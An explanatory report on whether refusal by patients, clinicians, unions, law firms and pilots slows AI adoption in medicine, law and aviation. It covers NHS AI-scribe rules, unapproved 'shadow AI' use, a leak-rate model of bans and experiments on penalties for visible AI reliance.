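# Can refusal by consumers, employers and professions slow the adoption of AI in medicine, law and aviation?

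## Who can refuse AI in medicine, law and aviation

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans and draft consultation notes, law firms use it to search case files, and airlines use it to plan maintenance. Manufacturers are also working on systems that might let one pilot oversee an airliner during cruise. Regulators decide whether some of these products can be sold. A product that the law allows still needs a buyer, a user and usually at least the tolerance of the patient, client or passenger, and any of these people can refuse. Whether refusal slows the adoption of AI or only makes its use less visible is an empirical question.

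*Refusal* is a decision by a consumer, employer, buyer or profession not to use, buy or accept an AI tool that the law permits. A patient in England can refuse an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The National Health Service (NHS) calls this ambient voice technology. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, clinicians must announce the scribe at the start of the session and respect the wishes of anyone who objects.

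An *informal brake* is anything other than a law or a regulator's order that slows the use of AI, including refusals and public distrust. Over about four months in mid-2026, the number of NHS patients opting out of data sharing rose by roughly 60,000. According to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*, the minister responsible blamed mistrust of Palantir, the US company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The platform is more a data system than an AI tool, but the episode shows how indirectly distrust works. Gloucestershire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *NHS Federated Data Platform* explains that patients have no specific opt-out from the platform, so they used one that does not affect it. The count still reached Parliament, and Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, note that in July a House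 of Commons committee recommended preparing to drop the platform when the contract's break clause opens in February 2027.

*Friction* is delay from contracting, IT work or staffing that nobody intended as a refusal. *The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* (Evans, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop where NHS buyers, vendors and clinicians described how this happens. Hospitals rewrite the national checking forms to suit their own risk tolerance and keep the changes quiet because they fear looking like outliers, so vendors answer slightly different questions for each hospital. Nobody in this account opposes AI, but from outside, a hospital delayed this way looks the same as one that has refused it.

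*Approved use* means using a tool that the user's organisation has checked and allowed, such as an AI scribe that has passed a hospital's safety and data-protection assessments. *Unapproved use*, also called shadow AI or shadow adoption, means using a tool at work without the organisation's permission. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026) found it by accident, as they report in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*. In the winter of 2023–24 they asked Swedish doctors how AI had changed their work, and doctors described using ChatGPT through personal accounts on their own devices. Petersson and colleagues apply two tests for shadow AI, a missing medical-device assessment and missing approval from the organisation. Only the approval test applies in other sectors, because tools such as a lawyer's chatbot don't need a medical-device assessment.

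### What the law already requires

In medicine, the legal limits on AI depend on what the software does. AI tools for diagnosis or treatment generally need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before companies can market them for clinical use, according to Rader and Brownstein. The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition for exclusion, as summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the agency also said it would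 generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a clarification that leaves most existing policy intact.

European rules also depend on what the software does. Software for diagnosis or treatment must pass a conformity assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, an AI scribe that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise probably is.

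A hospital can both enforce the law and refuse AI in a single memo to staff. ChatGPT has not been assessed as a medical device in the EU, so a Swedish hospital that forbids its doctors to use it for diagnosis is enforcing the law. If the hospital also forbids them to use it to tidy up meeting minutes, which Petersson and colleagues treat as technically legal, that is a refusal.

Aviation has the strictest legal limits of the three fields. A manufacturer must show the regulator that an aircraft's design meets airworthiness standards before it receives a type certificate, and later changes to the aircraft's systems need their own approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration also requires at least two pilots for airline flights, and EU rules do the same for jet airliners. Airlines therefore cannot yet choose whether to fly passengers with one pilot. Pilots' unions that campaign for two pilots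 are defending an existing rule rather than turning down a lawful tool, and any delay they cause will come through regulation.

Lawyers' tools don't need clearance or certification. The rules apply to the lawyer, who owes the client competence and confidentiality whatever software they use. Yu and Talwalkar (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people in the United States across four fields, but only two worked in law, so the evidence on lawyers is limited. Some vendors offer to cover a firm's losses from chatbot errors, yet one of the two said that the lawyer remains, to the client, "the sole responsible party for any mistakes". The other warned that putting client information into a chatbot without informed consent could breach the lawyer's duties.

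### Who can say no, and how

| Sector | Who | Means | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Hospital or other buyer | Does not buy the tool | Staff can open other tools on their phones |
| | Clinician | Leaves the tool unused | Some software runs in the background regardless |
| | Union | Bargains for notice, consultation or restrictions | Seldom obtains a veto |
| | Patient | Objects before or during care | Has to know about the tool |
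| Law | Client | Sets terms when hiring the firm | Has trouble checking compliance |
| | Firm | Bans or restricts tools | Cannot see personal devices |
| | Judge | Issues orders on court filings; gives AI evidence little weight | Reaches only one courtroom |
| | Bar | Issues guidance and disciplines members | Governs conduct, not products |
| Aviation | Airline | Does not order the equipment | Rivals may order it |
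| | Pilots' union | Bargains over contracts; lobbies regulators | Needs the airline or the regulator to agree |
| | Passenger | Books with someone else | Rarely knows what is in the cockpit |

Hospitals can refuse AI most directly, by not buying it. In England, this decision is spread across many buyers because each NHS body buys its own AI scribes. The national registry lists suppliers that certify their own compliance, and NHS England endorses none of them. Yu and Talwalkar distinguish an organisation's choice to buy AI from a professional's choice to consult it. A clinician can still decline to use a tool after the hospital has bought it, for instance by switching off the scribe for a highly sensitive conversation.

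Unions mostly bargain for a say in how AI is used. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The fullest public text is *AI and Technology* (2025), a clause agreed that August between Kaiser Permanente, a large US health plan and hospital group, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, a federation of its unions. It provides for a joint taskforce that discusses and recommends, and for notice of new AI that monitors staff. It gives the unions no veto, and its expected outcomes include "accelerated" implementation, so a union AI clause does not necessarily slow adoption. Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who watched the talks, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) that the main tension was over timing. Labour wanted a say from the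 moment someone defines the problem a tool might solve, and management doubted that this was feasible, partly because of confidentiality.

Patients' power to refuse AI varies a good deal. It is strong for AI scribes in England, because common-law confidentiality bars a clinician from using the tool if the patient dissents, and the doctor can easily type instead. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) argues that patients have a strong case for keeping their data or their care away from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but a much weaker one for requiring the hospital to maintain a separate AI-free service. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* similarly argues, from the patient's side, that a right to refuse is meaningful only where a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Patients also need to know that AI is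 being used, so formal disclosure rules make informal refusal possible. Since 2 August 2026 EU law has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and Italy requires it whenever AI plays a part in care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

In law, clients pay the bills and can, for example, require a firm to ask before running their documents through AI. But clients who pay by the hour often have a reason to favor AI because it could save them money, as one of the lawyers Yu and Talwalkar interviewed observed. A judge's order about AI in filings belongs with the informal brakes, even though it has legal force, because no legislature or regulator asked for it and it may not apply in the next courtroom. Bar guidance, such as the State Bar of California's on generative AI, is a clearer example of an informal brake.

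Passengers have the least power to refuse. They have no say over whether a captain uses the autopilot, whereas a patient who dislikes an AI scribe can ask the doctor to turn it off.

### Tools someone must buy, and tools anyone can open

Most of these differences in power depend on how a tool reaches its user. Some AI is part of equipment that an organisation has to buy, install and sometimes certify, such as scan-reading software on a hospital's imaging network or a flight-control system. Other AI is a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone.

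Buyers can effectively refuse AI that is built into equipment, because staff cannot install it themselves. A radiologist cannot privately connect a scan reader to the hospital's network, and a pilot cannot bolt a new system into the cockpit. US rules also bar airline pilots from personal use of their own phones and laptops at the controls in flight. When an employer refuses a chatbot, however, staff lose only the approved version. In a December 2025 survey of more than 500 US health workers, 17% admitted using unauthorised AI tools at work (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Wolters Kluwer, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in the subject because it sells clinical software to hospitals. People tend to underreport breaking rules, so the true figure is probably higher. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* describes hospital doctors adopting AI without institutional oversight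 and converging on a single platform of their own choosing. The effect of a ban depends largely on how much of the refused use continues in this way (the leak rate).

An individual can easily decline a chatbot by not opening it, but declining AI that is built into other systems can be close to impossible. Temsah and colleagues point out that a hospital may use language models for documentation, information retrieval and risk scoring all at once, so it is unclear what a patient who says "no AI" is asking staff to stop.

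A hospital can buy an AI scribe that writes directly into the patient record, but doctors can also quickly download one on their own. NHS England wrote its buying guidance for organisations and expressly excludes individuals who use "unauthorised applications", but it warns buyers that some staff will bypass the approval process.

By this reasoning, refusal should slow AI adoption most in aviation, where nearly all the systems that matter are part of the aircraft, and least in law, where a browser is enough for much of the work. In medicine, the effect should vary by product.

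### What would count as proof

Refusal slowed adoption if a tool came into use later than it would have had nobody refused. Researchers have to estimate the date it would have come into use without refusal, called the *counterfactual*, because nobody can observe it.

When a dispute over an AI tool runs alongside the other work needed to adopt it, the dispute delays adoption only if it lasts longer than that work. Suppose a hospital needs twelve months to connect an AI scribe to its patient records, and its nurses object but settle after eight. The scribe goes live in month twelve, as it would have without the objection. The effect of the objection is easy to misjudge because everyone involved will remember an eight-month dispute. If the connection had taken three months, the same objection would have delayed the scribe by five.

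Adoption figures can't show whether refusal delayed AI, because they record only when it was adopted, not when it would have been adopted without refusal. Low adoption could equally result from refusal, a shortage of money or a mediocre product. Evans and colleagues report that AI for reading stroke scans reached all 107 NHS stroke centres in England after the introduction of central funding and a ready-made purchasing framework. This suggests that money and paperwork can explain much of the slow adoption elsewhere, though nobody knows how many of the centres would have bought the software without that help.

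Promoters of AI in the NHS also have difficulty proving its effects. NHS England attributes about 110,000 additional patients treated in operating theatres to the Federated Data Platform. But Foxglove (2026), a group campaigning against the platform, quotes NHS England's own methodology page, which describes the theatre evidence as an observational before-and-after comparison that supports no conclusions about cause and effect. Similarly, a low adoption figure alone does not show that refusal slowed adoption.

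Adoption figures also tend to count purchases. A hospital that bought a thousand licences may have only a hundred users, while one that bought none is recorded as zero even if a sixth of its staff consult a chatbot on their phones. A study using these figures could therefore find that a ban had sharply cut adoption when it had only cut purchases.

Better evidence would compare hospitals or firms that refused AI with similar ones where nobody refused, over the same months, and measure unapproved use in both. The comparison is more reliable if the timing of the refusal was close to accidental. Union contracts are promising because they often expire on dates set years before anyone was arguing about AI scribes, so researchers could compare a hospital that bargained in 2025 with a similar one whose contract runs to 2028. Court orders that cover one judge's cases but not a neighbouring judge's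 allow a similar comparison.

Aviation has no neighbouring group outside the rules to compare against, because certification and crew rules cover every airline under a regulator at once. Researchers have to rely on documents that show the dates manufacturers and regulators planned for and the reasons they gave when those dates moved. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused a delay, particularly where union opposition, a safety analysis and an unfinished product could each explain it.

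## Why refusal might slow adoption, or only hide it

Defenders of refusal usually argue that while a hospital or law firm holds off on using an AI tool, someone has time to find out how it fails and write a standard for its use. Critics usually reply that doctors and lawyers keep using the tool on their phones, where nobody can learn how it fails. Both arguments draw on older work on what people do when they distrust a product or technology.

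### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a firm or institution starts to serve them badly. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain, which he called *voice*. Exit hurts the firm, but a manager who watches sales fall learns little about why. Complaining takes more effort, but the manager learns more from it. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives them a reason to complain.

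People refuse AI through both exit, as when a client moves to a law firm that keeps documents out of chatbots, and voice, as when a nurses' union bargains for notice of new software. Voice is more likely to produce standards, because a vendor can't learn from a lost sale what error rate the buyer would have accepted. A hospital could combine the two by turning a product down and publishing its reasons, though the NHS hospitals that quietly rewrite their checking forms do roughly the opposite.

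Whether people leave or complain also depends on the market. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain when a few firms dominate. They tested it on tweets to major US airlines and found that people tweeted more when service got worse. By this reasoning, passengers on a route with one carrier, or patients of the only hospital in town, would sooner complain about AI than go elsewhere. The airline result may not carry over to AI, though, because passengers can easily tell when a flight is late but not when software is in use in the cockpit.

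Hirschman also worried that easy exit could weaken voice. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to force an improvement.

Shadow AI could do the same to a hospital. A doctor who wants an AI scribe and can't get one has a reason to press the hospital to check and buy one. If a free app will do, the doctor has little reason to ask, and the hospital never hears from the person who knows best what the tool needs to get right. An employer that refuses AI can therefore lead its staff to a quiet exit of their own, and lose the voice that might have produced a standard.

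### Buying time to steer

The idea that delay has value in itself owes most to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

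Refusal keeps control easy, because a hospital that hasn't rebuilt its clinics around a tool can still give it up. But refusal doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and may hold it back, since many faults appear only in use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. Epic, a maker of patient-record software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions during testing relied partly on the doctor's own decision. A hospital would have been right to decline the tool, but the evidence for that came from hospitals that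 used it.

Collingridge's remedy was to move in small steps that people can reverse. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes can be found quickly and fixed cheaply. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs. He was most suspicious of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and his cases included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, including this advice.

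An airliner designed for one pilot would fail nearly all of these tests, because a manufacturer commits to a cockpit layout for decades and airlines would train crews and plan staffing around it. An AI scribe on a monthly subscription passes most of them, although cancelling gets harder once a hospital has laid off its typists. So Collingridge's reasoning supports early refusal fairly strongly for aircraft, but only weakly for software that a buyer can cancel within a month. For the scribe, he would probably have preferred a limited, monitored trial.

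He did think that affected groups should be able to block decisions. Learning by trial and error, he wrote, requires coordination between "disparate interest groups sharing power, each having a veto". This comes close to defending refusal by patients, unions and buyers. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people would get any influence over stronger parties. Their objection applies to airline passengers, for example.

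Delay also doesn't ensure that anyone can use the extra time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on the same dilemma, divides the ability to control a risk into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A pause provides none of these. A hospital that postpones a purchase for a year without assigning anyone to test the product ends up buying the same product a year later.

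### How slow adoption is without refusal

How much refusal can delay AI depends on how fast AI would otherwise spread. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would spread slowly, particularly in work where errors are dangerous. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, adoption by individual people or firms, and wider diffusion through society. Invention can progress very quickly while diffusion takes decades. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as scores for the risk of reoffending, and most still ran on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute this mainly to safety concerns, because testers find it hard to anticipate every condition a complicated model will meet. Regulators such as the FDA enforce some of the caution.

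Electricity is one historical parallel. Factories became little more productive for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because the benefit came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people.

The list of 50 is a poor guide to chatbots, though, because it covers systems that make decisions about people, and an institution has to choose and defend those systems. A doctor can ask a chatbot to draft a letter without anyone redesigning the hospital first. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's reply to the essay, accepts that institutions slow the spread of AI in safety-critical fields but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

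The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on more than 100 experts, also finds that deployment often lags behind capability and that the lag varies widely by sector. Coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training for doctors.

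That estimate comes from a 2022 article that predates ChatGPT and describes software that hospitals buy. A doctor who opens a chatbot on a phone skips all three steps. The lag therefore applies mainly to approved use, and unapproved chatbots keep improving in the meantime.

Bengio and colleagues also report a forecasting study in which experts expected the use of autonomous vehicles to remain limited in 2030, citing cultural resistance, infrastructure needs and regulatory pushback. This gives some support to the view that informal brakes such as cultural resistance slow adoption, but it is a forecast, and it concerns cars rather than medicine, law or aviation.

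Experts disagree about whether the lag will last. Some point to the rapid uptake of AI tools in certain sectors and expect deployment to accelerate once organisations see productivity gains and competitive advantages. Others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology becomes. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, cites Narayanan and Kapoor for the second view. Narayanan was a senior adviser to the report and Kapoor was in its writing group, so the two documents shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

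Both camps rely partly on the same survey, which found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. That figure makes adoption look fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of these people used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The figures are more than two years old and cover the whole economy, so they are weak evidence about doctors or lawyers today.

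The length of the lag matters a lot to anyone thinking of refusing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, similar to Collingridge's problem, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. If a tool will take five years to arrive anyway, a profession can run trials and write its standard without refusing anything, but if it will arrive within a year, refusal may be the only way to get the time.

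Unfortunately for the defenders of refusal, the tools that arrive within a year tend to be the ones that staff can open by themselves.

### Where the refused use goes

When an employer refuses a chatbot, staff still have the work that made them want it, such as a doctor's backlog of letters or the hundred documents an associate must summarise by morning. They can use personal accounts, which are cheap or free and often offer the newest models before any approved product has cleared its checks.

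Disapproval may also lead people to keep quiet about using AI. One of the two legal interviewees in Yu and Talwalkar's study said it had become "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work. Such shame would make lawyers talk less about their use, but it might not make them use it less.

The same study hints that refusal might prolong the distrust behind it. Interviewees in all four fields said people warmed to AI as they got more exposure to it, particularly when their organisation provided and supported a tool. One clinician said colleagues who had at first disliked AI were now trying a secure language model that the hospital had launched for everyone. If this is common, a hospital that refuses to offer a tool also keeps its sceptics from experience that might change their minds or confirm their doubts. However, all 16 interviewees either used AI tools at work or studied people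 who did, so the sample probably leans towards people who came round.

Hidden use harms standards as well as patients and clients. Nobody logs the errors, so a profession that refused AI in order to learn more first gains very little knowledge.

Refusal leads to much less hidden use if it stops a product from existing, because nobody can secretly use a specialised product that its maker has abandoned for lack of buyers. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) reviews about 160 sources on why organisations decide against building AI systems or abandon them. The reasons include customers who don't want the product, resistance from employees and users, and low uptake in a pilot.

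Defenders of refusal can claim only some cancelled projects as successes. The same list includes missing data, high costs, liability and a lack of support from management, and the cases that Chappidi and Singh collected from an incident database and a survey of practitioners often had nothing to do with ethics. A hospital or law firm that decides not to buy a system also won't stop general-purpose chatbots, which have hundreds of millions of other users.

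### A model of the leak rate

A small model can help show how much leakage is too much. Take all the uses of a tool that would happen in a workplace if the employer approved it. Let *a* be the expected harm from one approved use and *u* the expected harm from one unapproved use, both compared with doing the same work without AI. Let *L* be the leak rate, as a share of these uses.

Under open adoption, the average harm per use is *a*. Under full refusal, a share *L* of those uses continues at harm *u* per use and the rest stop, so the average harm over the original number of uses is *L* × *u*. Refusal lowers harm only if *L* × *u* < *a*, or *L* < *a*/*u*.

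*u* is probably larger than *a*, because nobody has tested the unapproved tool for the job, confidential details may go to a company that has no contract with the employer, and colleagues can't check for errors if they don't know the tool was used. If, for illustration, an unapproved use does three times the harm of an approved one (*u* = 3*a*), the break-even leak rate is one third.

| Leak rate | Harm under refusal, as a share of harm under open adoption |
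| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| One quarter | 75% |
| One third | 100% |
| One half | 150% |
| All use continues | 300% |

At a leak rate of one quarter, the employer has stopped three quarters of the use but removed only a quarter of the harm. At one half, the refusal has increased the harm, even though it has halved the use.

The critics' argument against refusal holds only if the leak rate is high and the gap between *u* and *a* is large. Unapproved use is sometimes no more harmful than approved use, and then refusal can't raise total harm even if everyone ignores it. For example, a doctor who uses a personal chatbot to tidy up meeting minutes that contain nothing confidential probably runs about the same risk as one who uses the hospital's version.

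The model understates the case for refusal in one respect, because it assumes that approval ends all unapproved use. Some people will prefer their own tool whatever the employer offers. If a tenth of use stays unapproved under open adoption, the average harm is 0.9*a* + 0.1 × 3*a* = 1.2*a*, and the break-even leak rate rises from one third to 40%.

It is too favourable to refusal in another respect, because *u* may depend on who ignores the ban. If only careless people ignore it, the remaining uses will be more harmful on average than uses were before the ban. An employer who estimated *u* from a general survey of staff would then set the break-even rate too high.

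### Counting the benefits

Counting only harm is one-sided, because a tool that nobody uses does no harm. Suppose each use, approved or not, also brings a benefit *b*, such as time saved or an error caught. An approved use is then worth *b* − *a* and an unapproved one *b* − *u*.

Even a modest benefit makes refusal harder to justify. As long as *b* is smaller than *a*, refusal is better only if *L* is below (*a* − *b*)/(*u* − *b*). If *u* = 3*a*, a benefit half as large as the harm of approved use lowers the break-even leak rate from one third to one fifth. The rate reaches zero when the benefit equals *a*.

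Beyond that point, refusal does worse than approved use in the short run at any leak rate, provided approved use does more good than harm and more net good than unapproved use. This holds whatever the exact numbers, even if approved and unapproved use bring unequal benefits. If unapproved use does no net good, or does net harm, the total under refusal is zero or less. If it does some net good, refusal keeps only a share of that smaller amount.

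A defender of refusal can dispute the first condition by arguing that the tool does net harm even when a hospital has checked it, as Epic's sepsis tool may well have done. Otherwise the defender has to argue that refusing now will, in the long run, lead someone to write a better standard than they would have with the tool already in use.

The standard then has to make up for the losses during the refusal. Suppose each use has a benefit of two units, and does one unit of harm if approved and three if unapproved. An approved use is then worth +1 and an unapproved one −1. With a leak rate of one quarter, a quarter of the refused uses happen anyway without approval, so a year of refusal yields an average of −0.25 per potential use. That is 1.25 less than the +1 from open adoption. If the refusal leads to a standard that cuts the harm of approved use by a quarter, each later use gains 0.25, and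 it takes five years to make up for the one year of refusal. If there was an even chance that somebody would have written the standard anyway, it takes ten years.

Even with a leak rate of zero, the payback period in this example is still four years, because most of the loss comes from benefits that patients or clients went without.

AI products change a lot in five years, so a standard for one version of one tool would probably be out of date before it justified the work of writing it. A standard for how people use such tools could last longer, for example a rule that doctors must check every AI-drafted note before signing it.

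Collingridge would add that the example leaves out entrenchment. If the only choice is between a good standard now and a weak one after every hospital has reorganised around the tool, the gain from refusing is much larger than a quarter. Average harm is also a poor guide in aviation, where a single crash can kill hundreds and a design can be unsafe for years before it causes an accident.

### What each side would have to observe

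If refusal gains time, we should expect three findings. Adoption should come later than at similar workplaces where nobody refused. Total use should fall, with a leak rate below break-even, or at least low enough for the later gains to outweigh the losses. And a safety standard that answers the refusers' objections should appear before the tool comes into general use. Similar workplaces or professions without a refusal should not acquire that standard too, because a standard that appears everywhere at about the same time would probably have come without the refusal.

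If refusal only hides use, purchases should fall while total use stays much the same. Unapproved use should rise after a ban and drop when the employer offers an approved version. If it doesn't drop, staff have some other reason for using their own tools.

Both could be wrong about a particular case, if friction or a poor product was what held the tool back.

Leak rates are easy to misread even with good data, because surveys of rule-breaking don't measure how many people would have used the tool if it were allowed. For example, if 15% of a hospital's staff admit to using unapproved chatbots and 60% would have used an approved one, the leak rate is a quarter, and refusal has reduced harm under the threefold assumption. If only 30% would have used an approved one, the leak rate is one half, and refusal has increased harm. Both calculations assume that people who break the rule use the tool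 as often as they would have with permission. If they use it monthly instead of daily, the true leak rate is far lower than these figures.

Network logs can help show how often staff use AI, but they miss use on phones with mobile data. Anonymous surveys cover that use but depend on honest answers. Comparisons between workplaces would be more informative if researchers asked the same staff, before and after a refusal, how often they use AI and for what.

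## Experiments on distrust of AI and on being seen to use it

It is hard to tell from surveys whether disapproval makes people use less AI or only say less about it. An experiment can test this by changing who is watching and keeping the rest of the job the same. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) did this on Upwork, an online marketplace where companies hire freelancers.

In July 2025, 450 US freelancers each sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, clock and truck. After choosing a category, they saw a recommendation from an AI system that they knew to be right 85% of the time, and could switch to it if it differed from their choice. The job paid $10, and about 30% of the workers would be invited back at double the pay, based partly on scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were right and, for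 two thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in the same job with the same AI.

Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when the specialist couldn't see them switch and on 26.2% when the specialist could, a drop of about 14%. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though the specialist could also see how accurate they were.

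Almog also counted the workers who, with the AI's help, beat the 85% it scored alone. They made up 24.7% of the private group and 18.5% of the watched group, a drop of about six workers in every hundred, or about a quarter of these successful collaborations.

Watched workers were no more selective about which AI recommendations they rejected. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the private group's switches to the AI's answer, and that group's gain from the AI fell from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the watched group's actual gain of 20.3. Most of the shortfall from always accepting the AI's answer arose even without an evaluator looking. A worker who always accepted it would have scored 85%, which is 5.9 points more than the private group scored, and being watched lowered scores by another 2.7 points.

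The paper uses a simple model to explain why a worker who wants the second job might give up accuracy. If the evaluator sees only accuracy, the worker should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p*, their confidence in their own answer, is below *κ*, the AI's accuracy. If the evaluator also marks people down for relying on AI, the worker should switch only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*, where *λ* is the penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers.

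Almog later had 93 returning workers score the profiles of other workers. A high score made a worker more likely to become the evaluator's partner in the next job, and the evaluator's bonus depended on that partner's accuracy. Evaluators still took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of AI reliance and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy, which gives an estimate of 0.36 for *λ*. A worker facing evaluators like these should therefore switch only when less than 49% sure of their own answer. The fear of a penalty was reasonable, at least if HR specialists think like freelancers.

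Half of the watched workers read that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform, but they cut their AI use just as much as the other watched workers. Many said the message had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

Workers also chose one trait for the public feedback on their profile. The share who picked confidence in their own judgement rose from 11.9% to 25.8% when the feedback would also show whether they had used more AI than average. The instructions had reminded that group that heavy AI use might worry future employers, which may explain some of the increase.

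### Help that nobody requested

People may also turn AI down when nobody is watching, if accepting it makes them feel less competent. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested this with vignettes, short invented scenes that participants read and answer questions about. In the first experiment, 761 full-time US workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others imagined ChatGPT or a colleague offering help without being asked.

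Unrequested help threatened people's sense of themselves as competent and independent more than requested help did. It also made them less willing to accept the help or to use it in future, and they expected less of the tool. Even requested help was more threatening when it came from ChatGPT than from a colleague. In a second experiment, with 571 people, whether the AI offered to help or simply went ahead made no significant difference.

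Harari and Amir randomly assigned the kind of help, but they could only measure, not assign, how threatened people felt. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that unrequested help puts people off than that threat is the reason. Losing control over the work could have a similar effect, and Harari and Amir accept that it may also contribute.

If the result carries over to real offices and clinics, it would affect approved tools most. A hospital that turns on AI suggestions in its record system gives every doctor help they didn't request, whereas a doctor who opens a chatbot on a phone has chosen to ask for help. Some people could therefore refuse an approved tool while using an unapproved one.

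### Changing what workers believe

Vendors tend to assume that sceptics would use AI if they knew what it could do. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) tested this in Denmark in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*. With the national statistics office, they invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations, including legal professionals, to a survey between November 2023 and January 2024, and 29% responded. They showed a randomly chosen group whether experts thought ChatGPT could halve the time needed for each of six typical tasks in their occupation.

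Seeing the experts' views closed 14.9% of the gap between what workers believed about their own time savings and what the experts believed. Between 55% and 85% of that change remained two weeks later. But the workers who had seen those views were no more likely to have used ChatGPT in those two weeks.

This is weaker evidence against the importance of beliefs than it looks, because workers' beliefs were only loosely tied to their plans, with a coefficient of about 0.2. For a worker whose estimate was 30 points away from the experts', closing 14.9% of the gap should change intended use by only about one percentage point (30 × 0.149 × 0.2). The experiment rules out a large effect from brief information, but stronger or repeated information might do more. The free version of ChatGPT was also far weaker then than today's models.

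Humlum and Vestergaard also asked workers why they didn't plan to use ChatGPT on tasks they thought it would let them do in half the time. The main reasons were a need for training (43%) and employer restrictions (35%), while fewer than 10% feared being replaced or becoming dependent on the technology. Restrictions were a bigger obstacle for people who handle sensitive information, such as lawyers and financial advisers. For many of these workers, the employer's refusal mattered more than their own doubts, though survey answers can't show how many would have used ChatGPT without the restriction.

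### How clinicians rate colleagues who use AI

Colleagues' disapproval can reduce a doctor's referrals and income. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed each of 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a US hospital group, one of three versions of a scene in which a doctor treats a patient with diabetes. The doctor used no generative AI, used it as the primary decision aid, or used it only to check a decision already made.

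| Average rating of the doctor | No generative AI | AI to check | AI as primary aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's overall healthcare experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

These are large differences. Presenting the AI as a check recovered a little over half of the points doctors lost for skill, but they still scored almost a full point below doctors who didn't use AI.

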